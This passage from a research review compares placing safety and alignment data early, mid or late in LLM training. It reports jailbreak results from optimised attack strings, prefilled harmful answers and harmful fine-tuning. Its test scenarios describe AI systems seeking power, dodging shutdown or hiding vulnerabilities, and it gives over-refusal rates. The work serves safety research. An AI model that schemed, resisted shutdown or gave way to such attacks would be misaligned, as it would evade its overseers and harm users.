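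When the researchers introduced the warning tags only during instruction tuning, the attack success rate after GSM8K was about 30%, compared with about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining data. This comparison comes closer to testing placement, but the two models differed in more than the position of the tags. The first had standard pretraining, while the second appears to have had the full set of interventions, which lowered the rate to 20.0% even without tags. The pretraining corpus also contained far more tagged text than the instruction data. The comparison shows that a small amount of tagging at the end did not replace the full pretraining recipe, but not how much of the difference came from timing.

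Other groups have since tested SafeLM. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) confirms that it keeps more of its safety after fine-tuning on GSM8K than a model with standard pretraining and safety post-training, but is less useful in general. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious weakness. Fine-tuning SafeLM on harmful examples raised the success rate of attacks above 75%, and the rate was still above 60% with SafeBeam.

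Studies also disagree about whether SafeLM refuses too much. Maini and colleagues did not find this problem on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that SafeLM refused 33.2% of the harmless prompts they tested. When they instead applied their own instruction tuning to its base model, refusals fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Some of SafeLM's resistance to attacks may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse, which depends on post-training as well as pretraining.

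### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of training

Maini and colleagues used their safety data from the beginning of pretraining. Sam and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, tested whether it would work as well if introduced later. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and added the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the run. Before that, each model trained only on safe text. A fourth model, labeled 100%, trained on safe text throughout, without these additions.

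Once introduced, the interventions continued until the end of pretraining, so they were active for 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens in the three treated models, although only part of this text was safety data. The researchers repeated the comparison without the warning tags, using only the rewritten text and refusals. Each run used 32 high-end GPUs for six to seven days, or about 5,000 GPU-hours, which explains why there are so few starting points.

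All models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included safety data, followed by one pass over GSM8K. At each stage, Sam and colleagues sampled replies in the ordinary way, choosing each token from the ten most probable. They also used SafeBeam for the models with tags. The table shows which starting points gave the lowest attack success rates.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
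|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | About 20%, possibly 0% | 0% |
| With an optimised attack string | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the base model that never received the interventions was the least safe. The two that received them partway through were the safest, followed by the model that had them from the start. This pattern held after instruction tuning. With SafeBeam, the model that had seen tags from the start did best.

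The differences were clearest after fine-tuning on GSM8K. With SafeBeam, starting the safety data at 0% was again best. The best start for ordinary sampling is less certain, because Sam and colleagues give about 20% in their main discussion but 0% or 20% in the figure caption. Either way, a model whose safety data started at 60% lost some of the advantage it had before fine-tuning. This is the strongest evidence in the study that a late start makes safety less durable.

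Large initial updates, which caused much of the harm from benign fine-tuning in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, also seem unlikely to fully explain this result. Sam and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 3% of the GSM8K run, to a peak of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If they used the same batch size of four as in instruction tuning, the roughly 7,500 training problems gave about 1,900 updates, including more than 50 during warm-up.

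In the fourth test, the search algorithm optimised an attack string for each model to make the model begin its reply with "Sure". Under ordinary sampling, the interventions' starting point made no noticeable difference. With SafeBeam, models whose interventions started at 20% or 60% resisted the attack far better than the model whose interventions started at 0% or the one that never received them. So even with tag-guided decoding, the earliest start was best only when no attack had been optimised against the model.

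Starting the interventions earlier did not make the models much less helpful. Under ordinary sampling, models with earlier interventions complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but the replies they gave were more helpful.

### What the linear probes measure

Sam and colleagues trained each linear probe on the last-token activations from 500 safe and 500 harmful passages of web text. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful passage higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

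Starting earlier clearly improved separation only when the data contained tags. The model that had tags from the start had the highest AUC. The trend was similar in the first and thirteenth layers, although separation was weaker there than in the final layer. Sam and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that early interventions reshape the model's internal representations.

The result with tags has a simpler explanation, which follows from how a language model predicts its next token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the score for the tag is

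$$z_{\text{tag}} = w_{\text{tag}} \cdot h$$

where $h$ is the (normalised) vector of final-layer activations and $w_{\text{tag}}$ is a vector of weights for the tag. A linear probe computes a score of the same form, $w \cdot h + b$, from nearly the same activations. Training on tags therefore directly rewards the model for making harmfulness easy to read in a linear way.

In harmful text, the tag appears with a probability of about 5% at each position, and in safe text it never appears. If a passage contains no tag so far and is harmful with probability $q$, the best prediction for the tag is therefore about $0.05q$. Training on 600 billion tokens provides more examples of this prediction task than training on 240 billion. That could explain both the higher AUC and the advantage of an early start with SafeBeam, which ranks candidate replies by this same probability.

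The network itself changed, and the similar trend in earlier layers suggests that the change isn't confined to the output. But the probes used web text scored for harmfulness in the same way as the pretraining data, so they measure how well a model recognises the kind of text that its tags marked. They don't show whether the model uses this ability when it responds to a user's request. The model with the clearest separation was not the safest under ordinary sampling, so separation alone does not determine behaviour.

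Clearer separation does not necessarily make a model harder to attack. Minder and colleagues removed the internal direction associated with refusal from several of their own models and found that the models with the most alignment training lost the most resistance to harmful requests. They suggest that a sharper internal representation of harm may give an attacker an easier target. The small improvement without tags is better evidence for a general effect of early data, because that data did not directly reward the model for a linear signal. To show that the effect matters for safety, an experimenter would have to change the representation and observe a corresponding change in the model's replies.

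### Is earlier better?

Later papers have sometimes simplified these findings. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as demonstrating that safety interventions have more impact the earlier they begin. Minder and colleagues cite it for the claim that earlier interventions make models more robust. The mistake is understandable, because the abstract of the January 2026 version states that earlier interventions generally give more robust models. But for ordinary sampling, which is how most people use language models, the results favour a start at 20% or 60% before benign fine-tuning and at about 20% after it. Only SafeBeam without an optimised attack, and the probes, consistently favour a start at 0%.

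This reversal is more notable because the 0% model saw the most safety data, which should have given it an advantage. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language and knowledge from safe text first. But their error ranges for ordinary sampling come from repeated sampling, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between pretraining runs. Without repeated runs, a modest difference between 0% and 20% could be due to chance.

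Where the early models did better, the amount of safety data may explain it. A model that started at 60% had the interventions for half as long as one that started at 20%, so its weaker performance after GSM8K could come from starting late or from seeing less safety data.

The learning rate is less of a problem here than in most comparisons of placement. Sam and colleagues used the settings of SmolLM2, a family of small open models whose learning rate stays constant for most of pretraining and falls only near the end. The rate was therefore probably the same when the interventions began at 20% as at 60%.

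But the design does not compare early data with late data. All three treated models received the interventions over the last 40% of the run, including the period when the learning rate fell, and differed only in how much exposure they had before that. No model stopped receiving safety data early, so the study did not test whether the effects of early exposure would last through hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text. No model received the data only in the last tenth of the run, where a developer would usually add it during annealing or midtraining. Even the model that started latest, at 60% of the run, had 240 billion tokens left, more than twice the length of the Olmo 3 midtraining stage.

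The gap between the treated models and the control may be larger than a developer would see when adding safety data to an ordinary corpus, because the control, the 100% model, trained only on safe text. In earlier experiments by Maini and colleagues, such a model had a higher attack success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K than one trained on unfiltered text.

Two newer results suggest caution about extending the findings to late placement. Minder and colleagues matched the quantity of safety text and found that early placement was better for values, but placement in the final stage was at least as good for resisting jailbreaks. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training on finished base models largely survived later fine-tuning on general data. Feng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect early exposure to help, which is that it stores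 a capability in features that later training disturbs less. However, their theory does not imply that starting at 0% must be better than starting at 20%.

### Safety verdicts throughout the corpus

Safety Reflection Pretraining, a method developed by Li and colleagues, also places safety data throughout the run, but in a different form. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words and insert a short verdict after each one, stating whether it is safe and, if not, what kind of harm it contains. A small classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, supplies the verdicts. The training text ends after an unsafe verdict, which teaches the model to stop writing. The SFT data has the same format, with a verdict on the user's request at the start of the reply and further verdicts throughout.

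This design addresses the tendency, described in the previous section, for a model to continue a harmful reply once it has begun one. The model checks its own text at regular intervals, which gives it several chances to stop. Li and colleagues compared intervals of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 words in smaller models of 360 million parameters. When they supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the model that checked every 100 words continued harmfully in 21.2% of cases, compared with 27.0% to 39.4% for the others.

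The main models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Li and colleagues used the verdicts in pretraining, SFT, both or neither. The table below shows the share of replies that complied with a harmful request. The first attack adds an optimised string to the request, and the second starts the reply with the first 20 characters of a harmful answer.

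| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in SFT | Optimised string | Start of harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| No | Yes | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Most of the improvement came from SFT. Adding verdicts to pretraining alone did not help, and with the optimised string the model complied more often than the untreated one. Li and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the pretraining and SFT data. When SFT continued the same behaviour, adding verdicts to pretraining reduced harmful compliance by more than half on both attacks. The model with verdicts in both stages also identified 91.2% of unsafe replies, compared with 80.4% for the model with verdicts only in SFT.

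The fine-tuning results somewhat support the idea that pretraining makes a behaviour last longer. Both models that had learned verdicts in SFT remained safe after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K. As Li and colleagues added more harmful fine-tuning, the model that had learned verdicts only in SFT soon stopped producing them, while the model that had also learned them in pretraining was more robust.

This robustness depended on two additional measures. The researchers mixed about 30 examples from the original SFT data into each fine-tuning set, and they changed the prompt format so that every reply began with a verdict. A company that controls fine-tuning through its own service could do both, but someone who downloads the model has no reason to. Without these measures, the attack success rate of the model with verdicts in both stages rose from 0% to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning and from 7.0%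 to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning, even though its pretraining data had included hundreds of millions of verdicts.

Li and colleagues also compared their method with filtering and rewriting in a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. A model could safely describe what a drug does, but was supposed to refuse when asked which drug would cause a particular harm. Models trained without harmful examples still learned to answer such questions by reversing the safe facts. After benign fine-tuning, models answered them in 43.2% of cases when the researchers had removed the harmful examples, 62.0% when they had rewritten those examples as warnings, and 2.2% when they had added verdicts to the filtered data. This suggests that cleaning a corpus has limited effect at any point in training, since a model can combine harmless facts into harmful answers.

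Every model that received verdicts in pretraining received them from beginning to end, so the experiments do not show whether verdicts in only the last 20% would have been enough. The comparison with SFT is better controlled than usual in one respect, because both stages had a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 512. However, the models with verdicts in pretraining saw far more of them, in a much wider range of text, and either difference could explain the benefit. Li and colleagues propose that larger models might keep much of this benefit with verdicts only in a later portion of the corpus, but they did not train a model that way. They base the proposal on their finding that verdicts learned in SFT alone became rapidly more accurate as model size increased.

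## The same alignment documents throughout, in midtraining or at the very end

None of the experiments above included models that received alignment data late in training. Tice and colleagues trained such models, including one that received its alignment data in the last billion tokens before post-training. They also used a different kind of data, adding documents about how AI systems behave instead of labelling or rewriting harmful text.

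### Models, documents and test questions

The models have 6.9 billion parameters. Pretraining covered 500 billion tokens of web text and midtraining another 50 billion, including 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to make the models familiar with the test format. A full run with post-training took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost about $35,000.

To measure misalignment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Most draw on articles, blog posts and podcast transcripts, and the rest on a textbook. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI system designing its successor can either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the current system's goals. The misaligned action usually has some appeal, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. The score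 is the share of misaligned choices, averaged over four wordings and both orders of the options.

For each article question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI system takes the aligned action and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The writing prompt contained the question, both actions, and an instruction not to quote the options. This produced almost 15 million documents, or about 11 billion tokens.

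Adding the alignment documents throughout base-model training reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the article questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, which had no corresponding documents. Removing most text about AI from the corpus reduced them less, to 31% and 22%.

A model that guesses, or always picks the first option, scores 50%, because the score averages over both orders of the options. The untreated model's 45% therefore doesn't mean that it consistently preferred the misaligned action in nearly half of the situations. It also had the strongest position bias of any model in the study. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the model a consistent idea of what an AI assistant would do, when it previously had almost none.

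### What each placement did to the base model

Tice and colleagues started the midtraining-only model from the untreated model's pretraining checkpoint. They made the very-end model by training the finished untreated base model on another billion tokens, half of them alignment documents and half replayed midtraining data. They repeated all three placements with the misalignment documents, then gave every model the same SFT and DPO.

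The table shows misaligned choices on the article questions. The last column uses the system prompt "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant."

| Documents added | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 500 million | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
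| Aligned AI, very end | 500 million | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 500 million | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned AI, very end | 500 million | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

In the base models, placing the documents later in training moved the scores further in both directions, even though the models that got them late saw only a tenth as many. For the alignment documents, the order was the same on the textbook questions, with scores of 5.9% when the documents were spread throughout training, 4.3% when they were added in midtraining and 0.6% when they came at the very end.

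Recency could explain much of this. The base-model test came directly after the final billion tokens, half of which were alignment documents. In the midtraining-only model, about 25 billion tokens of other text followed the average alignment document. These scores therefore show how strongly the documents affected the model when it was tested, but give little evidence of how long the effect lasts.

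The late models may not have needed all 500 million synthetic tokens. The researchers tested their models after every 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, which included about 84 million synthetic tokens, and scores usually reached their final level early in the stage.

### What remained after post-training

Post-training changed the order. The model trained on the documents throughout now did best, at 13.2%, but the model that received them at the very end was only two percentage points behind. The model that received them only in midtraining was clearly worse, at 24.2%.

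The midtraining-only model came last, whereas it should have come between the other two if alignment became more fragile the later a developer added it. The two late runs matched in synthetic text and learning rates, but they differed in the extra billion tokens, in how much ordinary text followed the documents and in how concentrated the documents were. The very-end run took about 240 updates, compared with about 11,900 for midtraining. Either the concentration or the shorter gap before SFT could have helped the very-end run, and the experiment can't separate them.

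The model with documents throughout leads by two points, which is weak evidence for early placement because that model was trained on eleven times as much synthetic text. It also had its own pretraining run, with the data in a different order, whereas both late models share a pretraining run with the untreated model. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, and their standard errors (1.5 points for documents throughout and 0.7 for the very end) reflect only variation in question wording and option order. Another pretraining run could easily reverse a two-point gap.

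The researchers also tried the three placements on a corpus without most of its text about AI, and tested all the post-trained models with no system prompt and with three different ones. This gives eight comparisons on the article questions, although they involve only two models per placement. The model given the documents only in midtraining did worst in all eight. The model given them throughout did best in seven, sometimes by as little as 0.1 points. The exception was the filtered corpus with no system prompt, where the model given them at the very end did best, with 11.9% against 15.6% for the model given them throughout.

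Retention, calculated from these scores, is a treated model's advantage over the untreated model after post-training divided by its advantage before. The questions for the base models began with a statement that the model was an AI, so the closest post-trained comparison uses the system prompt "You are an AI assistant." With that prompt, the model with documents throughout kept 81% of its advantage, the one with documents at the very end kept 61%, and the one with documents only in midtraining kept 54%. Without a system prompt, they kept 61%, 45% and 28%, respectively.

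These percentages depend on whether differences are measured in percentage points or odds. During post-training, the gap between the midtraining-only and very-end models grew from about 5 percentage points to 9. But the midtraining-only model's odds of choosing the misaligned action fell from seven times the very-end model's to 1.8 times.

Both late placements of the misalignment documents left the post-trained model about ten points more misaligned than the untreated one, but the model with eleven times as many of these documents throughout ended up eight points less misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But this model's misalignment rate had already fallen sharply before post-training, in the first 2,000 updates of midtraining, even though the share of misalignment documents stayed the same. The researchers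 found no obvious error in the setup, and with only one run, we can't tell whether the fall would happen again.

Adding the documents late reduced general abilities slightly less than including them throughout. Across seven benchmarks, the untreated post-trained model averaged 49%, both late models averaged 47%, and the model with documents throughout averaged 45%. The different data order may account for part of the drop to 45%.

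### Post-training that does not contradict the documents

All three models trained on alignment documents became more misaligned during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject matter. Their documents are about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, while the safety examples in the post-training data mostly concern users who ask for something harmful. The SFT and DPO data therefore did little to reinforce or contradict what the documents had taught.

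Fine-tuning examples that directly contradict the alignment documents can weaken their effect much more. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who assign trading crews according to a fairness charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter later conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for a control model trained without the charter documents. When the researchers changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the model followed the charter in only 13% of cases, compared with 5% for the control.

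In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter's rules about as often as before. SFT and DPO that hardly involve the same choices, as in the placement study, are therefore a mild test of how deeply a disposition is ingrained.

### Benign fine-tuning and a result that did not hold

Benign fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code generally did not change the post-trained models' misalignment rates. Tice and colleagues used the SFT learning rate for this fine-tuning, and they describe the results in the text without distinguishing between the three placements.

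The model trained without alignment documents also kept its gains from SFT and DPO, so this stability can't be credited to the documents. A retention test can only show that one method's effects last longer than another's if the effects of at least one of them fade.

The choice of data may explain why so little changed. The multiple-choice questions had already appeared in both midtraining and SFT, and the Python conversations came from the Olmo 3 post-training data. Qi and colleagues proposed that benign fine-tuning does harm mainly through large updates on unfamiliar replies. If so, familiar data should do less harm.

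The December 2025 version of the study reported a much more striking result after about 120 million tokens of benign fine-tuning. The untreated model and the one trained on misalignment documents returned to their base-model rates, losing what SFT and DPO had achieved, while the model trained on alignment documents stayed aligned or improved. That version used 500 million tokens of alignment documents, all in midtraining. Taken at face value, the result means that late documents changed the behavior a model returns to, while further training could undo the effects of SFT. That would be strong evidence that midtraining works differently from fine-tuning.

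The original finding had a confound. The model with alignment documents had also been pretrained and midtrained on the filtered corpus, and a filtered model without any alignment documents was stable too. More importantly, when the researchers ran a longer test with more data in a slightly different mix, they no longer saw models return to their earlier rates, and they concluded that they had mostly misread the original pattern. The February 2026 version reports no sign of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe.

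Fine-tuning on the harmful advice mentioned earlier was a harder test. Tice and colleagues trained only small adapters, which add new weights and leave the original ones unchanged. A judge model then counted replies to unrelated questions that were coherent but clearly misaligned. No choice of pretraining data, including the alignment documents, consistently protected against emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow subject to many others.

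The test covered the untreated and filtered models and the two with documents throughout, but neither of the late placements. Those used a tenth as many documents of the same kind, so they are unlikely to give better protection, though nobody has checked. Different documents may help. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) reduced such spread in a 120-billion-parameter model with midtraining documents that tied unsafe behaviour to a special context, but a simple prompt during fine-tuning worked at least as well.

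### Order or content

In an online discussion of the December version, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger asked whether the persistence came from the order of the data or from its content. He proposed a comparison that the study lacked, which would start with an ordinary model, trained with no filtering and no alignment documents, and fine-tune it on the same number and kind of documents. The model would then go through the usual post-training, followed by the benign fine-tuning. Roger gave a 50% chance that the effect would persist about as well as in the original model. If it did, there would be nothing special about putting the documents in midtraining.

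The researchers replied that they planned to study how much data is needed and at which stage. They also gave two reasons to prefer pretraining or midtraining. First, further fine-tuning often damages a model's existing abilities, so a developer may want to reserve the last steps of training for capabilities. Second, a model that starts post-training with aligned tendencies may be less likely to settle into a persona that only pretends to be aligned. The first reason would apply even if timing did not affect how long alignment lasts. The second is a hypothesis about post-training that the study did not test.

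The very-end model in the February version comes close to what Roger asked for. Tice and colleagues trained a finished, ordinary base model on 500 million tokens of the documents and then post-trained it. However, they mixed in an equal amount of replayed text, and the peak learning rate was nearly three times that of SFT. The documents' effect survived SFT and DPO even though they were not part of the original training run, and they worked better as a short additional stage than in midtraining. On this evidence Roger's guess looks right, at least for persistence through post-training. Benign fine-tuning, the last step of his proposal, can't settle the question because even the untreated model is stable.

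The result also makes the two methods harder to distinguish. About 240 updates on a finished model, with a fresh learning rate schedule, could reasonably be called fine-tuning on documents. The study includes neither a model trained on the same content through example conversations during SFT nor one trained on the documents after post-training, so it can't show that the effects of late documents last longer than those of ordinary fine-tuning.

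Baines and colleagues have since compared training orders using the base model Gemma 3 12B and 16 million tokens of midtraining data. One version trained on the documents first and then on 100 million tokens of instruction data. Another trained on the documents between the first 90 million and the last 10 million of those tokens. For a third, the researchers trained the base model separately on the documents and on the instructions, then added the two sets of weight changes together. All versions used the same documents, ordinary text and final task examples. This design isolates the effect of order much better than the placement study does, but the paper presents the outcome only as a chart and draws no conclusion about order.

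Another experiment kept the data's position in training fixed and varied its format. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an already finished Llama model with 8 billion parameters on either documents or question-and-answer pairs that encouraged compassion for animals. The model trained on documents scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for the one trained on pairs. This advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The format isn't necessarily responsible for the initial difference, because the loss covered whole documents but only the replies in the pairs. The model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens with the documents and 0.19 million with the pairs.

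### How close the test is to the training text

Roger also suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test. Even the late models, with 500 million tokens, had about 187,000 tokens per article question, all written from the question and its two answers.

The textbook questions offer some protection against this, because they had no matching training documents and so the improvement on them can't come from memorised answers. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same style, and the subjects overlap. In one of the published training documents, an AI system reviews another system's code, finds a subtle security vulnerability and reports it. One of the textbook questions describes an AI system that finds a subtle vulnerability in its own code and must decide whether to tell its supervisors. In many of the published examples,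 the aligned option is for the AI system to inform people or accept a restriction, at some disadvantage to itself. A model that had learned only this pattern would do well on both sets.

Documents less similar to the test worked much less well than the targeted ones. Tice and colleagues tried 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous character whose name was a new token. They attribute the weaker results either to the fiction resembling the test less or to it containing less about AI behaviour per token, since much of a story is plot and scenery. In the discussion with Roger, the researchers estimated that the stories about the new character contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of behaviour as the targeted documents. A fair comparison would need stories that describe AI decisions as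 often as the targeted documents do, but in different situations.

Baines and colleagues came closer to this by replacing the worked examples in their documents with the same amount of general description. Gemma 3 12B followed the charter in 65% of conflicts with the worked examples, 37% without them, and 22% in the control. Description alone had some effect, but most of the gain depended on examples of an AI system making the kind of decision being tested.

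Personality questionnaires test behaviour less closely related to the documents' content. In the base models, including alignment documents throughout training lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly affected broad traits such as openness and agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the differences. The model trained on the documents at the very end was a partial exception, since its psychopathy scores were near zero after post-training under every system prompt. This is some evidence for late placement, but it concerns one trait in one model.

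Olmo 3 7B, which is about the same size but was trained on roughly eleven times as much text, scored 15.2% on the article questions without a system prompt, the same as the very-end model. Better ordinary training can evidently reach the same level on this test without the targeted documents. Testing whether the documents still help a model that starts from that level requires larger and better-trained models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines this question with the same document set.

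## Safety text in the last 500 million tokens before fine-tuning

The alignment documents that Tice and colleagues placed at the very end of pretraining kept much of their effect through SFT and DPO, but their late runs differed in several ways at once. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made a narrower comparison. They made several copies of one partly trained model, gave each copy different text for its last 500 million tokens before SFT, and kept all later training the same. They also asked a different question, whether this last text affects how well a model keeps what it later learns in SFT.

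### Six copies of one model

The copies started from OLMo 2 1B after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. Each then trained on 500 million tokens from one of six sources:

- general web text
- web text selected with a different quality filter, called DCLM
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text
- normative text about how AI systems should behave, drawn from OpenAI's Model Spec, writing on alignment, preference feedback and surveys of users' values
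- safety text, which contains harmful requests, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions of those drafts

The safety corpus has only 219 million tokens, so the model went through it about 2.3 times.

All six models then went through the same SFT, on 100,000 instruction examples that included refusals of harmful requests, and the same DPO, on 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies scored by AI. Lu and colleagues repeated SFT and DPO with three random seeds for each model but did not repeat the 500-million-token stage, so their error ranges leave out variation between runs of that stage.

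### Refusal erosion and protection

During DPO, which rewarded generally helpful replies and did not target safety, the models became much less likely to refuse harmful requests. To measure the loss, Lu and colleagues start from the refusal rate, the share of a benchmark's prompts that a model refuses. If benchmark $b$ has $n$ prompts, the rate for a model $\theta$ is

$$R_b(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(\theta)$$

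where $r_i(\theta)$ is 1 if the model refuses prompt $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. For a model whose last stage used corpus $c$, refusal erosion is the drop in this rate between the end of SFT and the end of DPO:

$$E_b(c) = R_b(\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}) - R_b(\theta_c^{\text{DPO}})$$

Protection is the amount by which this drop is smaller than the drop in the model trained on general web text:

$$P_b(c) = E_b(\text{web}) - E_b(c)$$

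The table gives erosion in percentage points on three sets of harmful requests. The first row shows a model that went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT.

| Last 500 million tokens | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest-unsafe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 | 37.8 |
| General web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |

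On XSTest-unsafe, the web model's refusal rate fell by 51.9 points and the safety model's by 35.7. The protection was therefore 16.2 points, or about 32 of the benchmark's roughly 200 requests. Extra web text alone reduced average erosion by 5.6 points, and safety text reduced it by a further 8.2. These figures exclude test prompts that also appear in the sources of the safety text. The exclusion mattered mainly for BeaverTails, where 196 of 1,000 prompts overlapped.

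After SFT, the safety model refused 88.2% of the requests on average and the web model 89.5%. After DPO, the safety model refused about 64% and the web model about 57%. The late safety text had changed how the model responded to later training, but a developer who tested both models after SFT would have seen no advantage for the safety model. In a check on one seed, DPO changed the weights of both models by almost exactly the same amount, so a smaller weight change does not explain the safety model's higher refusal rate.

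The models were not perfectly matched after SFT, however. None of the other five differed significantly from the safety model in pairwise tests, but such tests easily miss small differences with only three seeds each. A joint test of all six gave an F statistic of 3.3 (p ≈ 0.04). The match in general ability also means little, because the models are so weak. After DPO, the web and safety models scored about 25% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, which is what a model would get by guessing among the four options per question.

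### Reinforcement learning and a second model family

The same difference appeared under reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues trained the web and safety models, after SFT, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several replies to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. The web and safety models learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy respectively. The web model's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points, and the safety model's by 6.1. Training on a second arithmetic task lowered their refusal rates by 18.2 and 10.5 points respectively.

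The effect was even larger in Pythia 1B, an open model with a different design and different pretraining data. Both versions started from a checkpoint at about 50 billion tokens. The safety version refused less often than the web version after SFT (79.6% against 84.3%) but more often after DPO (69.1% against 59.0%). Its refusal rate therefore fell 10.5 points during DPO, compared with 25.3 for the web version. This replication also included new runs of the 500-million-token stage, which makes it less likely that the original result came from one lucky run.

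The amount of protection also depended on other training choices. A single pass through the safety corpus gave most of the protection. When the preference data came from human votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, erosion was much smaller and protection fell to 2.3 points. With a lower DPO learning rate, both models lost less refusal. The safety model still lost less than the other model, but the two ended with similar refusal rates.

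### Which text protected refusals

Neither the DCLM web text nor the mathematical text gave protection. The normative text helped slightly on AdvBench and XSTest-unsafe but made erosion worse on BeaverTails. The normative corpus contained more explicit refusal language than the safety corpus, so copying refusal phrases seems unlikely to explain the safety corpus's protection. Lu and colleagues conjecture that safety reasoning and critique tied to harmful scenarios make refusals harder to erode.

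The synthetic educational text doesn't fit this explanation well. It gave strong protection on XSTest-unsafe, some on BeaverTails and little on AdvBench. Across the three benchmarks, the refusal rate of the model trained on it didn't differ significantly from the safety model's after DPO (p = 0.59), whereas the other four models refused significantly less often than the safety model. So the content of the last stage matters, but the experiment doesn't establish that it has to be about safety.

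The normative corpus had almost no overall effect, although it is the closest of the six in subject to documents about how an AI system should behave. This also limits what the study implies for alignment documents. But the corpus consisted of policy, discussion and survey material, and had few of the worked examples of AI decisions that made up the documents in the placement study by Tice and colleagues.

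### The order control

Lu and colleagues trained two more copies of the 49-billion-token model to test whether the safety text had to come last. Both received 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of DCLM web text, in opposite orders, followed by the usual SFT and DPO. The table shows refusal erosion for both models.

| Order | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest-unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
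| Web text first, safety text last | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text first, web text last | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

Refusal eroded by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when it came first. The model trained on safety text first lost about as much refusal as a model trained only on web text, and it lost more on BeaverTails. Training on a further 500 million tokens of web text had entirely removed the protection from the safety text.

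This comparison isolates position better than the placement experiments in earlier sections, because the two models trained on the same text, in the same quantity and format, with the loss on the same tokens. But it covers only a small range of positions. "First" here means 500 million tokens earlier, after the model had trained on 49 billion, so both runs placed the safety text late, within the last 2% of base-model training.

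The control therefore doesn't test exposure from the start of pretraining, and in experiments that do mix target data into pretraining, early exposure aids retention. It also doesn't test interleaved placement, where training on alignment text continues until the end. Tice and colleagues found that the effects of documents spread over the whole run lasted well, which is compatible with this result because some of those documents also came last.

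### Learning rates and the case for late placement

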